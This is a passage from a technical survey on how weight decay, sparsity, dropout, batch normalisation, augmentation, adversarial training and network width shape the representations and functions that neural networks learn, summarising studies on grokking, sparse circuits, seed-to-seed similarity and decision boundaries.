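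*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives the speed of this process for linear models. Some changes to the weights leave every training prediction the same. In the three-input linear network, for example, x₃ was always zero in training, so changing its weight has no effect on the training predictions. Only weight decay moves the weights along these directions. With plain gradient descent, each step multiplies that part of the weights by 1 − ηλ, so it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to shrink to 37% of its original size. For a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.001, that is 10,000 steps, even if the network fits its training data within 100. The measured delay in modular addition scaled as the theory predicts.

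An L2 penalty is added to the loss, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights directly. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a measure of its recent size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than under decoupled decay. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay.

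### Grokking without weight decay

In the setting with 40% of the pairs, networks trained without weight decay usually stay near chance on the test pairs. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this failure to rounding errors. After a network reaches 100% training accuracy, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change its predictions. They found that the gradient soon pointed largely in the direction of this scaling.

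The logits then grow until the computer can no longer calculate the loss accurately. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the right label's logit is about 16 higher than the others, this rounding removes the other labels' contributions. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, the gradient for the right label vanishes, and learning stops before the network has found the rule.

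Prieto and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways, all without weight decay:

- Using 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax delayed the failure and allowed more progress on the test pairs. Using 16-bit arithmetic brought it forward.
- Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits prevented the failure. Fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 200 units then learned modular addition, and the size of their weights rose substantially as they did so.
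- Removing the part of each gradient that points along the weights stopped the network from simply scaling up. Test accuracy then rose without the long delay. In modular subtraction, a Transformer reached 100% on the test pairs within 400 steps.
- Giving each number as a random 14-digit binary code, instead of a list of 113 values with a single 1, made memorising harder. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

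On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts weight growth, which keeps the logits small enough for learning to continue. The first two interventions are good evidence for this because they change the arithmetic or the softmax without adding a preference for small weights. The fourth also shows that the delay depends on both addition itself and how the numbers are presented.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay, for modular addition and subtraction with Adam, and again the weight norm rose. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that a two-layer network learned modular addition without weight decay from 80% of the pairs, and describes the role of weight decay as secondary, stabilising and simplifying the representation. Training on so many of the pairs makes this an easier test, since Power and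 colleagues had already found that grokking can occur without regularisation when the training set is large enough. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which the strength of regularisation changes the delay before generalisation and determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

Penalties other than L2 can also lead to grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition with an L1 penalty, and weaker penalties lengthened the delay before generalisation. The L2 norm of the parameters rose during training even though the network generalised.

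Two studies give weight decay a larger role. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming the angle-based structure in two-layer networks. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) calls weight decay the dominant factor and finds that only a narrow range of strengths works. In five configurations, networks began to generalise when their weights had shrunk to about the same average size. Other networks learned the rule while their weights grew, so that size cannot be a general threshold.

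The conflicting claims mostly concern different settings. Weight decay isn't necessary for learning modular addition, but with few training pairs, cross-entropy loss and ordinary arithmetic, it often determines whether a network learns the rule. A memorising network and one that has learned the rule can both have 100% training accuracy, but they give different answers on most of the remaining pairs. The two networks are matched on training accuracy but usually not on training loss, because weight decay keeps the loss above zero.

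### Sparse weights

Weight decay makes weights small but rarely sets any exactly to zero. A network with mostly zero weights has fewer connections to trace, which could make its solution easier to understand. To test this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small Transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest networks about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also required about three quarters of the activity values to be zero.

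To measure how simple the solutions were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it when every part outside the circuit was held at its average activity. The circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks with a similar loss on the original training task. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not easily replace it.

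The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two units in the first layer detected a quotation mark and its kind. Near the end of the network, an attention head (the part of a Transformer that copies information between positions in the text) copied the kind of mark to the position where the network had to close the quoted text.

A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and the full network did fail on long nested lists. Studying the sparse circuit also helped them find a weakness in dense networks of similar ability, which failed on the same kind of list, although this doesn't prove that the dense networks use the same method.

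Sparsity greatly reduces capability. With the total number of weights fixed, making more of them zero raised the training loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. Even so, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, and they struggled to keep networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Circuit size is also only a proxy for how easy a circuit is to understand. The bracket circuit uses six channels of activity, but these have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

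*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense networks.

Gao and colleagues also made a first attempt to link a sparse network to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse network together with maps, called bridges, that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Because they trained the sparse network to match the dense one, these results don't show that separately trained networks would reach the same solution.

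### Searching for a shared structure with L1 and pruning

If networks trained on the same task share an essential core mechanism, removing everything else should make them more alike. One argument for a shared core starts from the conjecture that a large network's best solutions lie in a single connected region of equally low loss, called a Rashomon ridge. According to this argument, small steps along the ridge cannot replace the mechanism that makes the network work, because they never raise the loss, so all the networks on the ridge would have the same core.

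A small informal experiment tested this prediction. The researchers trained two image networks on CIFAR-10, then continued training with an L1 penalty on every weight, which shrinks many weights to nearly zero. They then deleted the weights below a threshold of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Counting the networks trained with L1 from the start, they had 56 versions.

The researchers then compared the networks' predictions on handwritten digits, which none of the networks had seen in training. Networks with the same core should have responded in the same way. The cosine similarity between the predictions of different versions was generally above 0.6, but versions of the two original networks did not clearly converge with heavier penalties and more pruning.

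This is weak evidence against a shared core because the experiment started from only two separately trained networks and had no baseline for the similarity between unrelated networks. L1 training may also have failed to find the smallest version of each network.

The exclusive-or task gives a clearer reason to doubt the argument, because a connected region of perfect fits can contain different mechanisms and different functions. A network with four hidden ReLU units can combine the two formulas that Theiss and colleagues' networks learned, weighting the first by α and the second by 1 − α. The formulas agree on all four training points, so the loss is the same for every α from 0 to 1. Moving α smoothly from 1 to 0 replaces the first formula with the second and changes the label at the centre from 0 to 1. If the L2 penalty leaves out the biases, its lowest value is also the same for every α,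 so weight decay doesn't favour either formula.

### Penalties that make neighbouring units alike

A penalty can also act on activity. Researchers who model the brain often arrange a layer's units on a grid and train neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons tend to do. Truong and Hasson (2026), in *Beyond topography*, compared two ways of doing this:

- **Activation similarity** penalises neighbouring units whose activities have a low correlation across images.
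- **Weight similarity** penalises the distance between the incoming weights of neighbouring units.

The largest experiment used a ResNet34 network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with a grid of 256 units added before the final classifier. The whole network was then trained on 100 classes. The control networks had the same 256 units but no similarity penalty. Each condition had five runs, and the column headings below give the penalty strength.

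| Measure | Control | Activation 0.3 | Activation 1.0 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.2% | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Similarity to control before the grid | – | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Effective dimensions of grid activity | 52.9 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 38.1 | 21.2 |
| The same, ignoring overall size | 51.6 | 49.2 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 21.2 |
| Images that no attack changed | 25% | 29% | 36% | 40% | 50% |

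Accuracy was almost the same throughout, but the representations differed. The second row gives the RSA score between each penalised network and the control on 100 typical images, measured in the layers before the grid. The penalties therefore affected the features that reached the grid as well as the grid itself. Activation similarity moved the representation further from the control than weight similarity did. It is unclear how much of each difference is due to the penalty without the score for two control networks trained from different seeds.

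Effective dimensionality is roughly the number of independent directions in which activity varies. By this measure, activation similarity seems to have reduced the grid to a single dimension. Truong and Hasson found that nearly all the units shared one strong signal, which made the whole pattern larger for some images than for others. This satisfied the penalty by making neighbouring units highly correlated. When the researchers rescaled each image's activity to the same overall size, most of the dimensions reappeared, and classifying images from the rescaled activity lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Like the unused signal 3v in network B, the shared signal was large but mattered little for the output. Under weight similarity, rescaling made little difference, so differences in overall size did not explain the reduction in dimensions.

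The functions differed too. The last row gives the share of the 100 typical images whose label never changed under an attack tried at several strengths. The attack shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. The strongest weight-similarity penalty doubled that share. The penalties also helped against most kinds of random image noise, but the control was the most robust to randomly blackened and whitened pixels at four of the five noise levels.

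Weight similarity also made the networks more robust to noise in the weights of the final classifier, but activation similarity did not. Rescaling may explain part of this advantage. A network can reduce the distance between incoming weights by shrinking them all and enlarging the outgoing weights, without changing its function. Its hidden activity is then smaller, so noise of a fixed size in the outgoing weights disturbs the output less. The activation penalty does not encourage this rescaling, because correlation does not depend on scale.

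The networks in this experiment were also only approximately matched. Truong and Hasson selected each network at its lowest validation loss, measured on images held out from training. These losses ranged from 0.288 to 0.300, but the control networks reached their lowest loss after an average of 28 epochs, compared with 43 for the networks with the strongest weight-similarity penalty. Longer training could therefore explain some of the differences in representation and robustness.

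## Dropout, batch normalisation and altered training inputs

Some regularisers work without penalising weights or activity. Dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation alters the training inputs. Both affect the representation a network learns, as does batch normalisation. Dropout also makes networks trained from different seeds more alike, but large differences remain.

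### The penalty hidden in dropout

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's activity to zero with probability q, the dropout rate, and divides the activity of the remaining units by 1 − q. The division keeps each unit's average contribution to the next layer the same as without dropout. After training, users normally switch dropout off.

Suppose that dropout acts on the last hidden layer of a network with one output. For a given input, let zⱼ be unit j's contribution to the output, which is its activity times its outgoing weight. Under dropout, the contribution is either 0 or zⱼ/(1 − q). Its average is zⱼ and its variance is zⱼ² q/(1 − q). The units drop out independently, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error is

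(output − target)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σⱼ zⱼ²

*Implicit Regularization of Dropout* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) derives this penalty and a second term that vanishes as the training steps become very small.

The penalty discourages reliance on particular units. At a dropout rate of 0.5, q/(1 − q) equals 1, so the penalty is 1 for a single unit that contributes 1 to the output, but 0.1 in total for ten units that contribute 0.1 each. For two units that contribute 10 and −9, the penalty is 181, although their contributions also sum to 1. Weight decay penalises the first two arrangements equally, because its penalty on each unit is proportional to the unit's strength.

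Rescaling a unit doesn't change its contribution, so this penalty doesn't favour balanced layers. In the two-weight network, it is the same for (1, 4) and (2, 2). At a dropout rate of 0.1, however, it reduces the product of the weights from 4 to 3.6. If the network had 1,000 identical hidden units instead of one, the sum of their weight products would fall only to 3.9996. The same dropout rate can therefore worsen the fit of a narrow network much more than that of a wide one.

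Dropout can also favour one function over another when weight decay does not. In the earlier example with four training points, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) and 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) tied for the least total bending. The units' squared contributions at those points sum to 6 for the first function and, if two units each compute ReLU(x − 1.5), to 5 for the second, so dropout favours the second. The sum is 70 for the function with an unnecessary bump, because its units largely cancel one another.

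Zhang and Xu prove a more general result for two-layer ReLU networks with one input, an added linear term and a perfect fit. A small change to the weights can lower the penalty without harming the fit in either of two cases:

- The function switches between curving upwards and curving downwards more often than the data require.
- Two units that face the same way have kinks at different places in the same gap between training points, leaving aside the gaps at the two ends.

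### Training from the same start with and without dropout

The penalty is lower when units do the same job, so dropout should make the incoming weights of many units point in the same direction. Zhang and Xu call this condensation. They tested this prediction on networks with 1,000 hidden units, a hyperbolic tangent activation and one input. They chose a range of starting weights where condensation doesn't happen without an additional constraint, and trained networks from the same starting weights with and without dropout.

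The networks trained with and without dropout both fitted the training points well. Without dropout, the output oscillated much more between those points and the weights stayed close to their starting values, whereas dropout made the weights gather in a few directions. Networks with two hidden layers behaved the same way.

Other experiments support the penalty as the cause. The researchers trained a network without dropout until its loss was small, then added either dropout or the penalty alone. In both cases, the network moved to a condensed solution. Noise from small batches did not have this effect, even with two examples per batch. On 1,000 handwritten digits, networks trained with either dropout or the explicit penalty reached over 88% test accuracy, compared with 79% for networks trained with neither.

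Condensation also appeared in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where dropout reduced the number of distinct weight directions per layer. In two of the comparisons, the training loss was close to zero with and without dropout, and dropout raised test accuracy only from 98.1% to 98.7% on MNIST and from 59.2% to 60.6% on a small part of CIFAR-10. The gain was much larger for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, from 34.1% to 54.7%, but the network with dropout did not reach zero training error, so the gain can't be attributed solely to dropout favouring a different solution among those that fit the training data equally well.

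### Effects that need several inputs at once

Dropout can also change which relationships a network learns. In the exclusive-or task, neither input predicts the label by itself, so a network needs both. If dropout removes each input with probability q, it keeps all k inputs that an effect depends on with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. When q is 0.5, this is 50% for one input, 25% for two and about 6% for four.

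Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove that the average gradient for learning such an effect shrinks by the same factor. Dropout on hidden units does the same to effects that need several hidden units together. To isolate this result, Lengerich et al. trained networks on 25 inputs and a target of pure noise, so any relationship the networks learned was false. Dropout shrank the learned effects, especially those involving many inputs. Neither weight decay nor early stopping specifically targeted effects involving many inputs.

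Dropout's bias against combined effects of features is harmful when those effects are real. Lengerich and colleagues added k random features and an extra class to a dataset of news messages. The extra class was the correct label when all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate was 0.375 for one added feature, 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. For predicting bicycle hire demand, which depends on combinations of hour and day, the best rate was zero. They also argue that more training data can't remove the bias caused by dropout on the inputs, so networks trained at different rates end up with different functions.

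### Dropout and differences between seeds

Another question is whether dropout makes separately trained networks more alike. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, first measured how much networks differ without dropout. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The copies saw the training examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Their test accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%.

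The researchers recorded each layer's response to 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and computed the distance between the responses to every pair of images. They defined the consistency of two networks as the squared correlation between their lists of 499,500 distances, which is the square of their RSA score. Averaged over the 45 pairs of networks, consistency was high in the first layer and fell with depth to 44% in the last, an RSA score of about 0.67. Training networks on separate sets of images from the same classes caused a comparable drop.

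To locate the disagreement, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each class and compared the distances between the ten class averages. The consistency of these distances was 88%. Averages over random groups of images were less consistent, so averaging alone does not explain the high figure. The networks therefore arranged the classes in much the same way, but placed individual images differently within each class. The training task requires a network to separate the classes but barely constrains where each image lies within its class.

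The size of the disagreement depends on the distance measure and the network. The 44% figure is based on correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between two responses. With Euclidean distance, last-layer consistency was 74% for individual images and 95% for class averages. A seven-layer network had 71% consistency in its last layer with correlation distance. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, but rose to 84% in the penultimate layer.

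The researchers then trained ten copies of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8. Consistency between individual images in the last layer peaked at 64.7% with a dropout rate of 0.6. Leaving dropout on during testing and averaging the distances over ten random masks raised it to 67.8%, which still left about a third of the variation in distances unshared between networks.

Mehrer and colleagues suggest that dropout raises consistency by pulling images closer to their class averages, which are already in similar positions in every network. Above a dropout rate of 0.6, clustering kept increasing but consistency declined. At 0.8, the consistency of the class averages had dropped to 74%, so tighter clusters no longer made the networks more alike.

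Dropout lowered training accuracy, so the networks at different dropout rates were not matched on training error. Moderate rates still raised test accuracy. In the networks without dropout, consistency was highest after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy improved. Some of the gain in consistency from dropout may therefore come from a looser fit to the training data. Comparing the networks at equal training loss could test this.

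### Removing units after training

A network trained with dropout should be robust to losing units later. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how far this robustness extends by setting the activity of more and more units to zero, in random order, and measuring how quickly training accuracy fell.

The dropout experiments used networks with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the correct labels and others learned random labels, which a network can only memorise. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster. The networks trained on correct labels were similarly robust at all three training dropout rates.

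Morcos and colleagues' explanation is that a network can protect memorised information by storing it in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the network needs to withstand the dropout rate. This fits the penalty Zhang and Xu derived, which falls when several units share the same contribution. Higher dropout rates added little robustness in networks trained on correct labels, which suggests that robustness also depends on the structure a network has learned from the data.

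Batch normalisation gave broader protection against the removal of units. Morcos and colleagues trained eight 11-layer networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalisation and four without, then removed whole feature maps, which are groups of units that detect the same feature at different positions in the image. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust. The dropout tests used a different dataset and type of network, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods directly.

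The features differed too. Morcos and colleagues measured a feature map's class selectivity as

(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is its average activity for the class that activates it most and m₂ is its average activity for all the others. A map with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Batch normalisation lowered selectivity but increased the total information that each map carried about the class, which suggests that maps responded to several classes instead of one.

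In the CIFAR-10 networks, removing highly selective feature maps tended to do less damage than removing less selective ones, with a correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and importance. In the MNIST networks, the correlation was only 0.10. A researcher looking for units that respond to a single class may find more of them in a network without batch normalisation, but the network's predictions need not depend on those units.

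### Identifying the regulariser from activity

If each regulariser has a characteristic effect, we should be able to group trained networks by regulariser without knowing how they were trained. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, tried this with 80 networks on each of three datasets. For each dataset, 20 networks used batch normalisation, 20 dropout, 20 an L2 penalty and 20 none of these. All four groups had the same average test accuracy, at 98% on MNIST, 89% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 76% on CIFAR-10.

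They borrowed the idea of a functional connectome from neuroscience, where it describes which brain regions are active together. For each network, they computed the correlation between every pair of units in the fully connected hidden layers and ignored its sign. They then summarised the correlations in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the units:

1. Treat each unit as a point and each correlation as the strength of a link between two points.
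2. Find the strongest set of links that connects all the points without forming a loop. A network with 192 hidden units, as used for MNIST, has 191 such links.
3. Put the strengths of those links in order, and do the same with the remaining 18,145.
4. Compare two networks by the differences between their ordered lists.

A clustering algorithm then grouped the networks without being given their regularisers. Purity is the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their group.

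| Comparison | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types, ordered lists | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| All four types, raw correlations | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Batch normalisation or none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dropout or none | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| L2 penalty or none | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The raw correlations did little better than random grouping on the first two datasets. They compare units by position, but the order of hidden units is arbitrary. With the ordered lists, differences between regularisers were usually larger than differences between seeds. Some older topological methods separated all four types even better on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

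These results show a difference in activity but don't establish a difference in function. Networks with equal test accuracy can also have different training losses. Songdechakraiwut and Wu also searched for the best training settings, which could account for some of the separation if they differed between groups.

An earlier study, *Functional Network* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2022), also used the activity of fully connected networks to group them by regulariser. It concluded that dropout improves fault tolerance, while batch normalisation reduces it and makes networks more vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs. This appears to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation made networks more robust to losing units. However, Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy after removing units, whereas Zhang and colleagues based their explanation on properties of the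 graph of correlations between units.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training inputs while keeping their labels, for example by rotating, cropping or recolouring photographs or adding noise to them. In two-layer linear networks, input noise constrains the function but not the hidden similarity matrix. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) found that in larger networks, augmentation can also move the representation in an orderly way.

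One study trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and strengths of augmentation, then recorded each network's responses to 10,000 unaltered test images. It compared pairs of networks by an angle ρ, which is related to the Procrustes distance d between equally scaled tables by d² = 2 − 2 cos ρ. Networks A and B in the four-input example are 72° apart.

As training noise increased, the representation moved along an ordered path away from that of a network trained without augmentation. A linear model fitted to the other networks could estimate the noise level used to train a network from its responses to clean images. The order disappeared without the rotation that aligns one network's activity with another's, even though all the networks had the same seed.

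Weak augmentation changed the representation by no more than a new seed did. He and colleagues added noise to square patches of the training images and repeated the experiment with three seeds for both ResNet-18 and a vision Transformer. They compared the distance between augmented and unaugmented networks with the same seed to the distance between networks with the same augmentation and different seeds. The two distances were similar at low noise levels and diverged only when the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.2. Giving two networks the same seed therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a small change in training, because that change can lead to solutions as far apart as those from different seeds.

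Different kinds of augmentation moved the representation in different directions. Among eight kinds, including rotation, cropping and noise, the average angles between directions ranged from about 60° to 81°. Two random directions in a space with around a million dimensions would be almost exactly 90° apart, so the augmentations seem to share some effects.

When He and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities of networks trained with two kinds of augmentation, accuracy improved more for pairs with a larger angle between them. Averaging can raise accuracy only if the networks disagree on some images, so this result links the change in representation to a change in function. The networks trained for the same number of passes through the data, but this doesn't ensure the same training error, and stronger augmentation may have left some of them with a poorer fit.

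### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation. For each training image, it searches for the change, no larger than a limit ε, that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered image with its original label. Networks trained with a larger ε withstand larger attacks but are usually less accurate on ordinary images.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, argued that this training pushes different architectures towards the same representations. They first addressed a weakness of the usual comparisons. Features such as a dog's fur and ears appear together in photographs, so a network that relies on fur and one that relies on ears can have similar activity. To separate such features, they used image inversion:

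1. Choose a target image and a starting image from a different class.
2. Adjust the starting image until its representation in the first network is nearly the same as the target's. This adds mainly the features that the first network uses.
3. Give the adjusted image and the target to the second network. If it relies on other features, its representations of the two images will differ.

By this test, ordinary networks with different architectures were much less alike than earlier comparisons had suggested, but they were more alike when they were more robust to attacks. According to a blog post on the work, *a better index of similarity*, as a network becomes more robust, it also becomes more similar to less robust networks.

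Several other results also suggest that adversarial training makes networks more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined invariances, which are changes to the input that leave a representation the same. Networks with different architectures shared more invariances after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had the same effect on copies of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that it also made networks with different learning objectives more alike.

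*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) scores the similarity of networks by how well attacks designed for one work on another. Five ResNet-18 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different adversarial training method, had an average score of 3.15. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with a variety of ordinary techniques scored 3.27, so the adversarially trained networks were no more alike than these. The two groups differ in size and dataset, which limits the comparison.

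*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim more directly, with four similarity measures and three datasets. On ImageNet, representations of ordinary images became more alike on all four measures as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the overlap between nearest neighbours rose reliably. With inverted images, similarity increased on all three datasets. The evidence is therefore stronger that the features networks use converge than that their responses to ordinary images generally do.

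As robustness increased, the networks agreed less often on the labels of ordinary images. They disagreed much more often than their differences in accuracy required, although less accurate networks can disagree on more images. Two networks' representations were about as similar for images they labelled differently as for images they labelled the same, and by three of the four measures they were more similar for the images labelled differently.

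Klabunde and colleagues therefore suspected the final layer, which can turn the same hidden activity into different outputs, as in networks B and C. They kept the representations of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained a new linear classifier on each. The resulting networks agreed with each other more than the original robust networks or ordinary ones did, except in some pairs involving ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Higher accuracy can't explain the increased agreement, because the new classifiers were less accurate than the originals.

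They suggest that the original classifiers had too little time to converge, because the layers below them became similar only late in training. However, the new classifiers were trained on standard ImageNet images and lost some robustness. The experiment shows that the representations could support more consistent predictions, but not whether the improvement came from further training or from removing the adversarial changes to the images.

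## Width, architecture and activation function

Like the regularisers described so far, a network's type and size favour some solutions over others. Among feedforward networks, in which activity passes from input to output without loops, wider networks usually reach more similar solutions, and different architectures often learn different boundaries between classes. The activation function and the attention mechanism can also change what a network learns.

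### Width and hidden activity

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Such networks apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in an image, and their width is the number of filters in each layer. The networks in each group differed only in their random initialisation. The wider the networks in a group, the smaller the PWCCA distance between them (one minus their PWCCA score).

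Wide layers can look alike by chance, so Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the last layer of each network, whatever its width. They suggest two reasons why wider networks were more similar. First, a wide network may be more likely to contain a small subnetwork that happens to start with good weights, so two wide networks are more likely to share one. Second, if each unit's starting weights are random and independent, the similarity between two inputs, divided by the number of units, is an average over the units. The random part of that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of units, so widening a layer from 64 to 1,024 units cuts it to a quarter. Two very wide networks therefore start with nearly the same similarity matrix, although training can still make them diverge.

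Networks that were more alike were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and test accuracy. Width probably explains much of this, since it affected both distance and accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that more similar networks of the same width are more accurate.

A second experiment kept the architecture fixed and trained some networks on the true labels and others on one shared set of random labels. All of them reached a training loss near zero, so this comparison is better matched than the one between widths. The early layers were equally similar within both groups. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than those trained on random labels, though still far from identical. Networks that had memorised the random labels were no more similar to each other than to networks trained on the true labels. The agreement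 between seeds therefore depends partly on the structure of the data, not only on the shared architecture.

The step size matters too. Among 200 networks of one architecture trained with various step sizes and random starts, the activity in the eighth layer fell into five distinct clusters. Nearly the same five groups had appeared in earlier work that sorted the networks by how well they tolerated losing units.

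### The width at which a network just fits its data

Somepalli and colleagues measured the effect of width on the function instead of the activity. They took the planes through three images that they used for drawing class regions and turned the comparison of two drawings into a score:

agreement = (points on the plane with the same label in both networks) / (all points checked)

They checked 2,500 points on each of 500 planes, which takes 1.25 million forward passes per network. The inputs are blends of training images, and the score is one minus the prediction disagreement, averaged over the planes.

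They then trained versions of ResNet-18 with a width parameter from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard size, after giving 20% of the training images a wrong label. As width increased, test error fell to a first low point at width 4, rose to a peak at width 10 and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak came at about the width where the network first has enough weights to fit most of its training data, including the wrong labels.

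Agreement between seeds was high for narrow and wide networks but broke down near width 10, where the class regions also split into many small fragments. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of these fragments come from instability in training and aren't needed to fit the data. Wider networks gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels with fewer fragments. These images lay just inside a region of their wrong label at width 10 but well inside it at width 64, where the regions also had smoother edges.

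Narrow networks agreed closely for a different reason than wide ones. At width 4, the networks left most of the wrong labels unfitted, so they agreed partly because they couldn't fit the details on which they might have differed. A comparison matched on training error would exclude them. Among networks wide enough to fit the data, agreement rose with width, in line with the result from hidden activity. When all the labels were correct, agreement still dipped slightly near the same width, but test error did not peak.

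### Architecture families

Somepalli and colleagues also compared architectures on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each. The convolutional networks all drew similar class regions, whether or not they had skip connections, which carry activity past one or more layers. Three other types differed from the convolutional networks and from one another:

- a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer
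- a vision Transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses attention to combine them
- an MLP-Mixer, which also uses patches but combines them with fully connected layers

The fully connected network had the most fragmented regions. The widest convolutional network in the study had the highest agreement between seeds.

The table gives the agreement between seeds for four architectures and three training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) optimises for weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

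| Network | Adam | Gradient descent | Gradient descent with SAM | Test accuracy, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |
| Vision Transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Changing the training method shifted an architecture's score by 2 to 7 percentage points, while architectures trained with the same method differed by 13 to 19 points. Differences in accuracy could explain only part of that gap, since the MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision Transformer but agreed less from seed to seed.

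Mixup is a regulariser that trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Networks trained with and without it agreed on 77% of points for ResNet-18 and 81% for the vision Transformer. These figures are close to the agreement between seeds in the table, so mixup seems to have moved the boundaries about as much as a new seed does. The comparison is rough because the two sets of measurements may not have used the same training method or starting weights.

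A network's architecture makes some decision boundaries more likely than others but doesn't determine them. In distillation, a student network trains on the outputs of a trained teacher network. Students nearly always agreed with their teacher more than conventionally trained networks with the student's architecture and starting weights did, even when the teacher had a different architecture.

### A shared learning order

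Different architectures can nevertheless learn the same images first. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained copies of three convolutional networks on ImageNet: 27 of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet. For each architecture, they recorded the share of copies that labelled each image correctly at each stage of training. An image's accessibility score is this share averaged over all stages, so it is high for images that the networks learn early.

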